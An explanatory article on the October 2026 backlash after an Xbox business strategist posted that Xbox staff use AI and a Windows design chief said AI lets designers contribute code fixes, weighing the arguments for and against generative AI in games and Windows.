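# The October 2026 backlash over an Xbox strategist's admission of AI use

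## Xbox, generative AI and the dispute among players

In October 2026 two Microsoft employees angered many people by saying that their colleagues used artificial intelligence. Brandon Stirrup, a senior business strategy manager at Xbox, Microsoft's video game division, wrote a series of posts on X on 18 and 19 October. "We're using AI", he wrote, adding that the industry's leaders were afraid to talk about it and that saying so might get him fired (Gilbert, 2026, *Microsoft Employee Shares Their 'Truth' About AI Usage At Xbox & Beyond*). He had deleted his account by the evening of the 19th (Grayson, 2026, *Dear Tim Sweeney, You Could Learn A Thing Or Two*). In the same week Diego Baca, a design chief at Microsoft, said that AI had helped the Windows 11 design team "accelerate significantly" and that designers were now contributing to code fixes (Hales, 2026, *We expect more from ourselves,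 too*). "Microslop" was the favoured insult in the social media response to his remarks, according to TechRadar's *This is how Linux goes mainstream*.

Both men were talking about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. They do not seem to have coordinated, and one was discussing Windows rather than games. But the anger was similar, and in Stirrup's case it was directed at a division that had spent eight months assuring its customers that AI would not spoil their games.

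### Xbox within Microsoft

Xbox turned 25 in November 2026. It began as a console and now covers three businesses: consoles, a subscription service called Game Pass that offers a library of games for a monthly fee, and a large group of studios. Microsoft bought many of those studios. Its purchase of ZeniMax included Bethesda, which makes *The Elder Scrolls* and *Fallout*. Its purchase of Activision Blizzard, for $75 billion according to Fortune (2026), added *Call of Duty*, *World of Warcraft* and *Candy Crush*, which is made by Activision Blizzard's mobile division, King.

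When Microsoft (2026) announced new leadership for Xbox in February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the division had nearly 40 studios. The number has since fallen. In July Xbox agreed to part with Compulsion Games, Double Fine, Ninja Theory and Undead Labs, according to Insider Gaming. Nusca (2026) counted five studios in *Microsoft’s Xbox will cut 3,200 jobs and divest five studios*. The fifth may be Arkane, which reportedly had until mid-November to find a buyer.

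Gaming brings in only 6% of Microsoft's revenue, and the console makes up 80% of the Xbox business, according to Hinchliffe (2026), in *How Microsoft’s new Xbox chief is resetting one of the company’s most*. Xbox spent more than $20 billion on content and hardware over five years, not counting Activision Blizzard, and its annual revenue fell by nearly half a billion dollars. In the quarter before the July announcement, hardware revenue dropped by a third. The restructuring that followed will cut 3,200 jobs, a fifth of the staff.

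Asha Sharma has run the division since 20 February 2026, when she replaced Phil Spencer, who retired after 38 years at Microsoft. Sarah Bond, the president of Xbox, left at the same time. Sharma had no background in games. She had been chief operating officer of the grocery delivery company Instacart and then, for two years, an AI executive at Microsoft. On her first day, she promoted Matt Booty to chief content officer. He leads all the studios except the makers of *Candy Crush* and *Minecraft*, which have reported directly to Sharma since July.

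Xbox's leadership briefly included a third person, Helen Chiang, who became its first chief operating officer in July and left Microsoft on 23 October, four days after Stirrup deleted his account. Gematsu's *Xbox chief operating officer Helen Chiang steps down after three months* (2026) gives no reason for her departure, and an Xbox spokesperson declined to discuss it. No public information connects her departure to Stirrup.

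### What Asha Sharma has said about AI

Sharma first commented publicly on AI as head of Xbox on the day she took over, in a memo to staff that Microsoft published on its corporate blog on 20 February. The memo committed to great games, the "return of Xbox" and the "future of play", and addressed AI under the last of these. She wrote that as AI and ways of charging for games evolved, the division would not pursue "short-term efficiency" or "flood our ecosystem with soulless AI slop". (AI slop is a dismissive term for low-quality material mass-produced with AI.) She added that games would always be "art, crafted by humans", and made with "the most innovative technology provided by us".

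Sharma's memo rejected short-term efficiency as a motive and slop as a result, but it did not rule out AI, and its phrase about innovative technology allowed for it. The memo was not a pledge to keep AI out of Xbox games, so Stirrup's claim that Xbox uses AI does not contradict it. Insider Gaming's *New Microsoft Gaming CEO Has No Tolerance For ‘Bad AI’* reported that Sharma made a similar distinction in an interview with *Variety* a few days later, when she said she had no tolerance for "bad AI" and credited great stories to human beings.

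Many players still distrusted Sharma, mostly because of her professional background. Fortune quoted one X user who expected Microsoft to "shove AI into everything at Xbox". Seamus Blackley, one of the console's creators, thought her real job was to wind Xbox down gently while Microsoft focused entirely on AI.

Over Sharma's first weekend in the job, her X account answered players who wanted to talk about games, and some of them accused her of using a bot to write the answers. *New Xbox CEO Gets Targeted for (Supposedly) Using an AI Bot* (Palumbo, 2026) reproduced a sample of a few short sentences that praised a player's list of favourites, named *Halo* and *Valheim*, asked whether the player had seen every ending of *Chrono Trigger*, and closed with thanks. Players also noticed that her Xbox profile was only a month old but already showed a good deal of playing time.

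Sharma replied by 24 February. She wrote that faking it "would be a terrible idea and wouldn't work", that the hours were explained by her family sharing the profile, and that "yes, I'm writing my own posts". The case against her rested on tone, which is poor evidence because plenty of executives wrote bland, grateful messages long before chatbots existed. Outsiders cannot check her denial either. The episode does show that players needed little evidence to suspect AI in the first week.

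For some months she seemed to be trying to calm them. She dropped Gaming Copilot, an AI assistant for players, from the consoles. According to *Not an Allbirds Moment* (Herrera, 2026), she said at a *Fortune* conference in June that AI might invent new genres but should not be "painted all over the experience", and joked that Xbox was not about to become "xbox.ai".

By autumn, Sharma's emphasis had changed. On 13 October, five days before Stirrup's posts about Xbox, she announced Xbox Labs, a new unit that Law (2026), in *Xbox boss Asha Sharma reveals new division*, described as a response to AI-made mash-ups of existing games. She went further in her 12 November statement for Xbox's 25th anniversary, saying that one person would soon have abilities that had once required whole nations. Goldman (2026), in *Na 25-lecie marki szefowa Xboksa chwali przede wszystkim AI*, used that line as a headline,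 and the Polish magazine subtitled the article "The future in the colours of slop". Sharma also said that the largest studios would pursue ambitions far beyond today's games, as quoted by Gilbert (2026) in *Asha Sharma Issues Statement On Xbox's 25th Anniversary*.

### Four uses of AI

People in this dispute use "we're using AI" to mean at least four practices, and someone can reasonably accept one and loathe another.

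The most mundane use of AI is office work, such as having a chatbot summarise a report or draft an email, and players never see the result. Microsoft sells tools for this widely. In Windows 11, users have been able to right-click a file and have Copilot, the company's AI assistant, summarise it, turn it into a list of questions and answers, or compare it with another file, though TechRadar reported in October that Microsoft was withdrawing those menu options. Stirrup wrote that "hundreds at Xbox" should stop pretending not to use AI. If he meant office work, he was almost certainly right, but players can't infer anything about the games from that.

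AI that writes code is closer to the product. In the mash-ups that prompted Xbox Labs, for example, people had AI combine the code of separate games. The most popular combination let the blocky hero of *Minecraft* fight the bosses of *Elden Ring*. Law thought the same job would have taken developers years. Some of this work goes to a coding agent, an AI model that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again with little human help. Stirrup's own demonstration was vibe coding, which means describing the desired software to an AI and accepting its code with little or no reading. Professional programmers also use AI for much smaller jobs and check the results.

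An asset is any piece of content that ships in a game, such as a picture, texture, voice line or 3D model. When a developer uses generative AI to make assets, players see or hear the output. In 2025 Activision, by then part of Microsoft, acknowledged on the store page for *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* that it had used generative AI tools in developing some of the game's assets. In principle, an artist can still inspect an AI-generated picture and repaint or discard it before release.

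Nobody can do that when AI generates content during play. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who talked with players. A language model wrote his replies live, and a second AI system spoke them in the voice of the late James Earl Jones. Xbox has shown little enthusiasm for this kind of use. Sharma said in June that developers can already run AI models on the console's own graphics chip, but that the Xbox community had not made it a priority.

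### The objections

Artists object first to how companies built the tools. Companies train image generators on enormous collections of existing pictures, mostly without the consent of the people who made them. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on games and films, sued the companies behind Stable Diffusion and Midjourney over this in January 2023, along with two other artists. The objection applies most strongly to game assets made with AI and has little to do with uses such as summarizing a sales report.

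The fear for jobs is separate from the question of consent, as *Fortnite*'s Vader shows. Jones's family had approved the use of his voice, but SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, still filed a labour complaint, alleging that an Epic subsidiary had replaced performers' work with AI without bargaining over it. The July cuts at Xbox make the worry more pressing, though Sharma attributed the division's problems to having "spread ourselves too thin" and did not blame or credit AI.

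On quality, the critics can quote Sharma, whose phrase "soulless AI slop" is as harsh as any of theirs, and Stirrup, who called the game he had vibe coded "bad but improvable".

Energy and hardware come up less often than other issues in arguments about art, but they may cost players the most money. Some players give environmental impact as one reason for refusing to buy games made with AI, according to Bea (2026), in *Xbox manager says AI is already being used in game development*. AI companies' demand for memory and storage has also left console makers short of both. Final Weapon's *XBOX Planning ‘Significant Layoffs’ in the Coming Months* (2026) published a letter to staff of 10 June in which Sharma and Booty reviewed their first 100 days. They wrote that component prices had risen to "over 5x" those of two years earlier and that Xbox could not build as many consoles as people wanted to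 buy. Clownfish TV's *Xbox CEO says spending ‘cannot continue’ as layoffs loom* highlighted these passages. Players who avoid AI-made games may therefore still pay more for a console. This is an odd objection to aim at Xbox's studios, though, because memory would cost about the same if they stopped using AI.

### The arguments in favour

Stirrup himself made most of the arguments in favour of AI. Berlik (2026) reported in *Menedżer Xboxa wychwalał AI i rozwścieczył graczy. Po fali krytyki zniknął* that Stirrup claimed work that used to take a porting team months now takes a weekend. Porting a game means adapting it to run on a different machine from the one it was made for. If his claim is true, it is also the strongest evidence for the people worried about jobs.

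His commercial argument was blunter. He wrote that a developer who refuses to believe that AI has a place in the future "should not be in the business of being a business". Bea treats cost savings as something that companies with shareholders like to advertise. Capcom, Square Enix, Sega, Nexon and Activision are among the many large companies that have used AI in games or pledged to. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, promotes the technology energetically on social media. The cost argument fits poorly with Sharma's February memo, in which she said Xbox would not chase short-term efficiency.

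The most attractive argument is about access to game development. "Anyone can build a game", Stirrup wrote. His own game had taken three hours, and he wondered what he could do in a year with two people to help. Sharma's anniversary line about one person with the abilities of a nation is a grander version of the same idea. Small teams should gain the most, since they have the least money and the fewest people.

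Yet many of the loudest opponents are small teams. Bea names Finji, the publisher of *Tunic*; ConcernedApe, the developer of *Stardew Valley*; and Strange Scaffold, which made *Clickolding*. Perhaps the people who would gain from AI are those who cannot yet make games, and established independents have reason to dislike the competition. Or perhaps the independents care about doing the work themselves and do not want AI to do it for them. Either way, their refusal counts against Stirrup's claim that gaming was merely "pretending" not to use AI. Bea concedes that nobody knows what share of the industry uses it, but calls the claim that everyone does "clearly false".

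Players are also split, and some have begun to act on their views. The extract from Bea's article in Slashdot's *Xbox Manager* (2026) mentions a browser extension that makes AI disclosures more prominent on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. Disclosure here means telling buyers or the public that AI was used, whether by choice or because a rule requires it. Some developers put labels on their games certifying them as free of AI. But many players and developers who oppose AI elsewhere make an exception for code.

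## Brandon Stirrup's posts of October 2026

Stirrup first posted about using AI to write code, the use of AI that players tend to mind least. Over the weekend of 17 and 18 October, he made his first video game, a small one, by giving instructions to a coding agent. According to GamesRadar+'s *Xbox business manager says devs not using AI*, he announced on X that he had "vibe coded a bad but improvable game in two days" and concluded that "anyone can build a game". He also posted a recording of the agent repeatedly testing and revising the game, and explained that the video stuttered because the agent was taking screenshots to check its work.

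Stirrup said the game took two days from start to finish, of which he "only spent three hours actively". Hindustan Times' *Xbox exec Brandon Stirrup admits widespread AI use in gaming industry* (2026) and Gilbert both give the time as three hours, while GamesRadar+ put two days in its headline. Müller, in *„Vielleicht werde ich gefeuert“*, reports both figures for German readers.

One beginner's weekend is weak evidence for a claim about "anyone". Stirrup was new to making games but not to AI. Parrish (2026) pointed out in *Xbox Manager Tries To Legitimize AI In Wild Rant* that his LinkedIn page repeatedly mentions AI as part of his daily work. Stirrup also cheerfully admitted that the game was bad, and making a bad game is a low bar.

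### The posts about the industry

On Sunday Stirrup turned from his own game to other people's. He wrote that if he was "fired tomorrow", it would be because he had told people "the truth that nobody wants you to know", which was that "you can make a game with a simple prompt" and have it tailored to your tastes. He also connected the risk of being fired to Xbox's own use of AI, saying he was "happy to take the hit" if it allowed his colleagues to be open. Hales (2026), in *We're using AI*, combined the two ideas in a headline early on Monday, and most later coverage did the same.

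Some accounts date the posts to Sunday and others to Monday. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and Gilbert reproduced four of the posts with their numbers. Based on those numbers, all four were posted within about two hours on Sunday 18 October in Pacific time, the time zone of Microsoft's headquarters.

| Pacific time | What Stirrup wrote |
|---|---|
| 4.17 pm | He would take the hit if "hundreds at Xbox can stop pretending that they're not using AI" |
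| 5.08 pm | "Gaming is the only industry slow-walking the transition because users have negative sentiment" |
| 5.54 pm | Gaming's leaders alone are "afraid to talk about ai"; "Users want the truth. We're using AI" |
| 6.24 pm | Some people would persecute him for saying it, but "we use AI, just as all companies do in 2026" |

The last three posts are dated 19 October on Gilbert's page because it was already past midnight in Greenwich. Grayson also places them on Monday, though it was still Sunday across the mainland United States.

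The times of two of the harshest posts are less certain. In one, Stirrup called gaming "the only industry pretending not to use AI". In the other, he told any developer "refusing to believe that AI has a place in your future" that they "should not be in the business of being a business". According to PC Gamer's *Xbox biz guy deletes his X account*, he deleted his account less than 24 hours after the second post, so he probably wrote it on Sunday evening or Monday.

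Much of the coverage left out another post, the one closest to Stirrup's job. "There's no point in a five-ten year plan absent AI in 2026", he wrote, because events would overtake everything in it. He said a company with such a plan was "planning for a fake future".

### Stirrup's job

Stirrup was a senior business strategy manager. Tech4Gamers' *Laid Off Xbox Employee Defends Microsoft; Says Everyone Need To Embrace AI* says that he had worked on the business side of Xbox Game Studios since 2022, after other roles at Microsoft, and that he described his work as devising strategy rather than engineering. Someone in that position may see budgets and schedules that most developers don't, and could know a good deal about what AI is saving or what managers hope it will save. But he did not make games for Xbox or speak on its behalf.

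Several outlets overstated Stirrup's seniority. Hindustan Times called him an "exec" and GamesRadar+ "a higher-up", while PC Gamer's "biz guy" was more accurate. The label matters because Asha Sharma would be speaking for Xbox if she said it uses AI, whereas Stirrup was giving one employee's opinion. At 7.43 on Sunday evening, Pacific time, Holly Green wrote on Bluesky that he was "confirming that Microsoft/Xbox is using AI in games development". He had no authority to confirm anything, and the four posts that Gilbert reproduced don't mention game development. Bea's headline also added that detail almost two weeks later.

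Stirrup had held these opinions for some time. Xbox laid him off in July 2025, during a round of job cuts that Tech4Gamers blamed on Microsoft's $80 billion investment in AI. He still defended the investment, calling himself an avid user of AI and arguing that people who didn't embrace it would lose out to those who did. By October 2026 he was back at Xbox, though it is unclear when or how he returned.

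This history makes it harder to dismiss the posts as flattery of an employer, since he had said much the same when Microsoft was letting him go. It also fits poorly with his advice, because he had embraced AI as enthusiastically as anyone and still lost his job.

### What "we" covered

"We're using AI" could describe almost any company. Stirrup did not say which tools he meant or what people did with them, and the meaning of his "we" seems to have changed during the evening.

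At 4.17 Stirrup wrote that "hundreds at Xbox" were using AI. Even 999 people would be less than 8% of the nearly 13,000 Xbox will still have after its current job cuts. He presumably meant only those who hide their AI use. He gave no basis for the figure, and nobody outside Xbox can check it.

Two hours later, Stirrup was using "we" to mean the whole company and comparing it with "all companies". Read that way, the claim is true but nearly trivial, because ordinary office work would satisfy it.

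Xbox's leaders had already been more specific than this in public. Phil Spencer, while he still ran the division, said that it used AI mostly to protect its networks, which had too much activity for human moderators to handle alone, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Spencer insists that Xbox isn't mandating AI in game dev*. In February 2026 Sharma and Matt Booty, the head of most of the studios, told Windows Central that Xbox would use AI as a productivity tool but that management would not require it in game development, according to Video Games Chronicle's *‘We need to draw lines on what we won’t do’*. Booty said that developers were free to use AI to write code or check for bugs, and that there were "no directives on AI coming down", as quoted in Tech4Gamers' *Microsoft Does Not Force Its Studios To Use AI*.

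Eight months before Stirrup's posts, the man in charge of the studios had told the public that Xbox developers could use AI for code. Stirrup added no details about specific games, studios or assets. The closest he came was his claim that a weekend can now replace months of a porting team's work, but as Berlik reports it, this was a general statement about the technology, not about a particular Xbox port. He did not say that any given Xbox game contains AI-made art, so his posts are not proof that one does.

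If he was right about the hundreds, though, he did reveal that employees were hiding a practice their own leadership had publicly allowed. That is plausible, because permission from the head of the studios may matter little if the artist at the next desk loathes the technology, and it may matter even less on social media.

Xbox's leaders discussed AI in the February interviews, which also counts against Stirrup's claim that gaming's leaders are afraid to talk about it, at least as far as his own bosses are concerned. Parrish, who disagreed with him about nearly everything, thought this claim was true, and it has some support. Gilbert noticed that Sharma's statement unveiling Xbox Labs did not mention AI specifically, although the new unit looked like an AI division.

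### The reaction

Grayson wrote that posters like Stirrup get "absolutely obliterated in the replies", and Berlik described sharp criticism from the gaming community. Neither quotes an individual player, so it is hard to tell whether most of the anger was about the use of AI, the sneer at developers who refuse it, or the suggestion that customers' feelings were an obstacle. Players shared screenshots of the posts on X and Bluesky and discussed them on Reddit's gaming and PC forums. Slashdot linked to one of the Reddit threads as an archive after the original posts were gone.

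Game developers' reactions are harder to find in the coverage, which is odd given that Stirrup had told some of them to leave the business. Bea lists studios that reject generative AI and companies that have adopted it, but they already held these positions and were not responding to him. The same is true of two stories that GamesRadar+ advertised beside its report. The head of *Kingdom Come: Deliverance 2* called replacing developers with AI a "fundamentally flawed idea", and an executive at Saber, another game company, predicted that a game good enough to be "the Half-Life 2 of AI" would change people's minds. Developers plainly disagree about AI, but how they felt about Stirrup is mostly guesswork.

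Hales's report appeared at about 4 a.m. Seattle time on Monday and Gilbert's two hours later, before most of Stirrup's colleagues had started work. These early reports mainly relayed what he had written, and the mockery came on Tuesday. Grayson praised him, with heavy sarcasm, for making a fool of himself and then logging off, and urged Tim Sweeney of Epic Games to do the same. Grayson's more substantial complaint was that it was already "extremely well known" that some developers at Microsoft's studios use AI. Parrish likewise objected that people already knew the supposed secret about making games from prompts, and that Microsoft had just launched Xbox Labs in response.

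Few people publicly supported Stirrup. Gilbert, the friendliest of the journalists, summarised his aim as raising awareness and hoped that he would not lose his job over it. Müller considered him unusually frank and shared much of his argument, that publishers were cautious about discussing AI because players are sceptical. Neither journalist said that developers who refuse AI should find other work. Grayson does not report any comment from Sweeney, an obvious potential ally, and mentions him only as another offender.

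### The deletion and what followed

Stirrup deleted his X account on the evening of Monday 19 October. An unnamed Xbox source told PC Gamer that he did so because of "the volume of replies he was receiving", as quoted by Grayson. This is the only explanation anyone has given, and Stirrup has not publicly confirmed it. It is consistent with the known facts, since his posts had been spreading for a full day by then. No source reports that Microsoft asked him to delete the account.

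Berlik wrote that he had removed his social media profiles. The plural seems to be a mistake, or at least an exaggeration, because Parrish was discussing the contents of his LinkedIn page on the same day.

There is no report that Microsoft dismissed or disciplined Stirrup. On 20 October, Berlik found no sign of either, and Müller wrote that nobody knew whether he faced consequences inside the company. Bea's headline on 31 October still called him an Xbox manager, but this is weak evidence that he had kept his job, since it may have described his role when he wrote the posts. As far as anyone knows, the question of whether American labour law would have protected him did not arise.

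Microsoft appears to have issued no statement about the posts, and Stirrup to have said nothing further. The company had little to gain by commenting, since a denial would have contradicted Booty and an endorsement would have meant defending the remark about developers. Without a clarification, readers had to decide for themselves what "we" meant, and many chose the broadest meaning.

### The argument

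Stirrup never set out his case in order, but the posts fit together into something like this:

1. Every company uses AI.
2. Game companies hide their use of it because players object.
3. Hiding it slows adoption.
4. Studios that refuse AI will fail.
5. Therefore the industry should admit that it uses AI, and everyone should accept it.

Bea considers the opening claim false if it means every game studio, and whether gaming is more secretive than other industries is also open to doubt. Parrish disputes the idea that the industry is pretending, but some of the evidence Parrish gives supports it. Parrish points to the many developers using AI who have demos at Steam Next Fest, a regular showcase of upcoming PC games, and to publishers who constantly talk about AI. But Parrish also cites the frequent stories of studios getting caught after failing to disclose their AI use, and those studios were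 presumably pretending. Since the industry contains both kinds of company, "the only industry pretending" is a poor description of it.

But suppose that everything in the first four lines is true. The conclusion still does not follow.

Stirrup calls for openness about AI use, but if players dislike AI so much that companies hide it, a company that admits using it should expect to lose some customers. A cynical executive could agree with Stirrup on every point and decide to use more AI while saying less about it. Adoption might be slower, but the customers would stay. To rule this out, Stirrup needs a further premise, either that players will stop objecting once they know or that faster adoption is worth more than the lost sales.

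Stirrup may well have believed that players would come round, and there is a respectable argument for that view. The first studio to admit using AI takes all the abuse, so each studio waits for another to go first. If they all admitted it at once, no single company would stand out, and players who wanted new games would have to accept it. This would explain why he appealed to a whole industry and to "hundreds" of colleagues. But the argument depends on "every company" using AI. If even a modest number of good studios don't, unhappy players can buy those studios' games instead, and the studios have every reason to advertise that they work without AI.

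Stirrup's call for acceptance is weaker, because a practice can be universal and still be objectionable. The prediction that those who refuse AI will fail gives a studio owner a reason to use it, but it gives players no reason to enjoy the result. Nor does it address the complaint of an artist whose pictures went into an image generator without permission. To "accept" something can mean admitting that it is happening or dropping one's objections to it. Stirrup's claim that "everyone else accepts reality" is plausible in the first sense, but his argument depends on the second.

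The meaning of "using AI" shifts similarly. The claim that every company uses AI is plausible if summarising a sales report counts, but the prediction of failure is only interesting if it concerns AI used to make games. Players object most to AI-made assets. A studio that summarises its email with Copilot and draws every picture by hand already uses AI under the broad definition, so it isn't one of the refusers who are supposedly about to fail. Under the narrow definition it does refuse, but then it is false that every company uses AI.

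Stirrup's remark that "Users want the truth" suggests a better argument for admitting AI use, one that needs no prediction about who will survive. If players object to AI, then its use matters to them when they decide what to buy, and a seller should not hide what matters to the buyer. Most of his critics ought to agree, since players who install the browser extension for Steam's disclosures are asking for exactly this. The drawback, from his point of view, is that the argument supports only disclosure, and players who are told about the AI can still decline to buy.

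There is also a decent case for openness inside the company. Managers cannot check work for AI errors or write sensible rules about the tools if employees don't say they are using them. This argument depends on Stirrup's word that hundreds of people were quietly using AI, but people who dislike AI can still accept it.

His strongest point may be the neglected one about planning. A big game can take five years or more to make, so a studio that starts one now has to guess what tools it and its competitors will have at the end. Ignoring AI altogether would be a bad bet that the tools will hardly change, and a strategist is well placed to say so. Still, a studio can plan for AI without adopting it. It could take AI very seriously and decide that its best course was to sell handmade games to people who will pay for them.

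The critics' best argument, which Parrish put crudely and well, is that Xbox is a business, businesses need customers, and gamers hate AI. Stirrup treated "negative sentiment" as a reason why the industry was failing to face reality. But what customers want is a large part of reality for a company that sells entertainment, and going slowly because they dislike something is ordinary commercial prudence. Parrish linked the point to a run of recent disputes, including one over a trailer that Jagex, the developer of *RuneScape*, took down. Müller's example is a remaster of an old favourite that Sega had to withdraw from sale, with only 18% of ratings positive.

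Parrish also compared the posts to the promotion of the metaverse and of NFTs, tradeable digital certificates of ownership, when companies likewise warned consumers to get on board or get left behind. The comparison is a little unfair, because many developers have found real uses for AI and few ever found one for NFTs. But it is a good reason to want more than a confident prediction, particularly from an employee of a company that sells AI. The critics are also making a prediction, that players will keep refusing games made with AI. People often buy things they say they disapprove of, and even if dislike of AI can make a remaster fail, players might still buy a really good game made with it.

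## The Windows 11 design team's use of AI

Diego Baca's remarks about AI made the news a day after Stirrup's, but the two stories were separate. Baca works on Windows and was answering a complaint about how it looks. He also spoke with an authority that Stirrup lacked, because he was describing his own team.

Journalists give different titles for Baca. Windows Latest's *As Windows 10 hits EOL, Microsoft says it's designing Windows 11* (2025) called him Microsoft's Design Director. A year later, the Chinese news portal Sina's *五年了还在修！微软承认Win11界面太乱* (2026) called him vice president of product design, and TechRadar's *Windows 11's new internet speed test was built in a flash* called him vice president of design for Windows. Most likely, Microsoft promoted him in between and reporters paraphrased the new title. In an older speaker biography for Microsoft, Baca wrote that he managed the Windows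 design team.

### The exchange with Chris Pirillo

Chris Pirillo, a technology blogger, asked Baca on X about the mismatched styles in Windows 11. Pirillo has long noticed such inconsistencies. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to UI Consistency?* cited him in a complaint that users of Windows Vista, released in 2007, were "never more than two clicks away" from some visual lapse.

Baca accepted the criticism in a reply that Hales reported early on Tuesday 20 October, Seattle time. "We expect more from ourselves, too", Baca wrote. In 新浪网's Chinese version of the reply, he called consistency across Windows a shared expectation and said work on it was speeding up. He added that AI had "already helped our design team accelerate significantly" and that "we're even seeing designers contribute directly to code fixes".

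He gave no timetable and did not say which parts of Windows the work would cover. 新浪网 also pointed out that he had left open whether a "fleet of agents" would rebuild the interface automatically. The phrase, which seems to come from his reply, suggests a much more ambitious project than a designer correcting a button.

Microsoft's managers had already made most of Baca's points. Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, had promised to fix "inconsistent dialogs", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft exec responds to Windows 11 AI controversy*. He was responding to criticism of his earlier remark that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS". Fortune (2025) reported that Liz Danzico, who runs design at the division behind the Copilot chatbot, told a conference in December 2025 that everyone in her studio should become "AI-native" by the end of the financial year. Her design and research team had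 about 200 people. Baca's statement that designers were now changing the code of Windows was new.

### Old and new styles side by side

Microsoft released Windows 11 in 2021 with a new visual style, but built the system on much older software and did not redraw the whole interface. Pureinfotech's *7 changes Microsoft must make to fix Windows 11 in 2026* calls the result a "Frankenstein" interface.

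A good example is AutoPlay, the box that lets users choose what to do with a USB stick or phone when they plug it in. 黑白 (2026), in *Win11大换血！新版界面曝光*, explained that the old box dates from Windows 8, which Microsoft designed for touchscreens, and appears in the top right corner because a finger could reach it easily there. It looks out of place on a Windows 11 desktop. The replacement, which was in preview by August 2026, opens in the middle of the screen with rounded corners and larger icons, and lets users decide whether Windows should remember their choice.

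The window that shows the progress of a file copy is older still, with a design that Qué!'s *Windows 11 al fin se moderniza* (2026) traces to Windows 98. Microsoft has replaced that design by rebuilding the window in WinUI 3, its current toolkit for windows, buttons and menus.

Windows still has two places to change settings, the modern Settings app and the much older Control Panel, because some hardware depends on the older one. Marcus Ash, Microsoft's vice president of Windows design and research, said in an interview that a customer's driver, the software that lets Windows operate a device, may rely on the old functions. MPAK's *Вице-президент Microsoft объяснил, почему в Windows 11 есть элементы с дизайном 20-летней* (2026) relayed his explanation to Russian readers. A Microsoft design lead quoted in Windows Latest's *Microsoft is going after every part of Windows 11's legacy UI* (2026)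 gave the same reason for moving printer and network settings slowly.

This limits what Baca's team can gain from AI. A designer might be able to draw and code a replacement for a Control Panel page in an afternoon, but if the page survives because removing it might stop an office printer from working, someone still has to do the harder work of finding out which printers would break.

### How a designer might fix a fault

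AI should help most with small faults. *Windows 11 is getting a 4-pixel upgrade* (Endicott, 2026) is about a four-pixel change to the Start menu's search box, which Endicott took as a sign that Microsoft was getting serious about consistency. Traditionally, a designer who spots such a fault writes a report with a screenshot and the correct measurements, then waits for an engineer. The engineer also has crashes to fix, so the fault may remain for years.

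With a coding agent, the designer could do most of the work. A plausible version goes like this:

1. The designer tells the agent which box is wrong and what size it should be.
2. The agent finds the line of code that sets the size, changes it and builds a test version.
3. The designer checks the result on different screens, in light and dark modes and with enlarged text, and asks for corrections.
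4. The designer submits the change, with pictures from before and after, to the engineers responsible for the Start menu.
5. An engineer reads the altered code, runs the automated tests, and accepts the change or sends it back.

The last step matters because a designer can see whether the box looks right but may not be able to tell whether the code is sound. The agent might have changed a measurement that twenty other boxes share, or added an exception for this one box that looks fine now but causes trouble at the next redesign. An engineer who knows the code should catch both mistakes, but if nobody reads the code, the designer is vibe coding.

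Baca's wording fits this division of labour, since people who "contribute" to fixes presumably do not approve them alone, but his quoted remarks do not mention review. It is unclear how much time the arrangement saves overall, because designers wait less but engineers have more changes to read, many from people who cannot answer technical questions about their own code.

### The "Microslop" reaction

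The reaction was hostile. TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features* described "quite a stir online", with angry "Microslop" outbursts on social media.

The nickname "Microslop" was about ten months old. In a blog post welcoming 2026, Satya Nadella wrote that "we need to get beyond the arguments of slop vs. sophistication". Ed Bott, a veteran Windows journalist whom Siegler quotes, says that the internet responded by making the nickname the most popular meme of the new year. Futurism's *Windows Pain* called this an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to discourage something makes it spread. By October people were ready to apply the word to any news about Microsoft and AI, so its appearance under Baca's post is weak evidence about what he had written.

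Many players who dislike AI art make an exception for code, which was largely what Baca was talking about. The comments still caused anger because people worry that Windows will break, whereas their worries about games concern the art and the artists. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Copilot will 'finish your code before you finish your coffee'* reports that when Microsoft made this boast on X, some replies asked whether Copilot was why Windows updates had so many bugs. People also cannot easily avoid Windows at work, while they can choose not to play a particular game.

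A handful of posts can show that some people were furious and why, but not how common the feeling is. Windows Latest puts the number of Windows users at 1.5 billion, so even 10,000 angry posts from different people would represent one user in 150,000. The people who reply to a Microsoft executive on X are also an unrepresentative sample, because users who are content with Windows, or have never thought about it, have no reason to write.

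Bott has a somewhat better sample. He follows user forums closely and, in a passage Siegler quotes, estimates that about 99% of the comments on AI features amount to "Please stop". Forum users are still not typical, and this is one man's impression. More importantly, his estimate is about complaints over AI features inside Windows. Someone could be sick of Copilot buttons and not care whether Microsoft's designers use AI to fix a search box.

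Microsoft was removing some of those buttons that week, including Copilot's right-click options for files. This was a small victory for people who wanted less AI in Windows, but TechRadar judged that Baca's remarks had "overshadowed" it. Microsoft can show users fewer AI features while its staff use more AI to build the product, much as Asha Sharma dropped Gaming Copilot from the consoles some months before she announced Xbox Labs.

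### David Fowler on typing code

Six weeks before Baca's reply, David Fowler had gone much further. Fowler is a Distinguished Engineer at Microsoft, one of the company's highest technical ranks. Abhijith (2026) reported his view on 5 September in *Microsoft engineer says "typing code is absolutely over"*, an article about agents and Microsoft's tools for programmers. The headline also included the claim that "Windows 11 is already being built that way".

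Abhijith added the part about Windows. Fowler is known for his work on programming tools, including Aspire, which helps developers build applications from several connected services. His opinion on the future of typing does not show how much of Windows is written by agents. An engineer who no longer types code could still check every line an agent writes.

If Fowler is right, though, the work Baca's designers are doing is less surprising. Having to type code was much of what kept designers out of it. When an agent writes the code, designers and engineers differ mainly in what they know to ask for and which mistakes they can recognise. Designers have an advantage with visual problems such as a crooked menu, while engineers know more about nearly everything beneath the interface.

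### The built-in speed test

The clearest example of the method came two weeks after Baca's reply and also involved him. Windows 11 already had a button to test internet speed, but it opened a web page run by Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Users asked for something better. Ash wrote on X that "within a day, Diego had a working prototype", and that Microsoft's connectivity team then worked with partners to bring it into Windows. By 2 November, Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test unfinished versions, were trying a speed test that runs inside Windows.

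The one day covers only Baca's prototype, so it can't be compared with the time an ordinary feature takes from request to release. A prototype has to work once, on its maker's computer, while the finished feature has to work on hundreds of millions of machines with all sorts of network equipment. AI clearly shortened the prototype stage. It is harder to say how much it shortened the rest, because the connectivity team and the partners also worked on those later stages.

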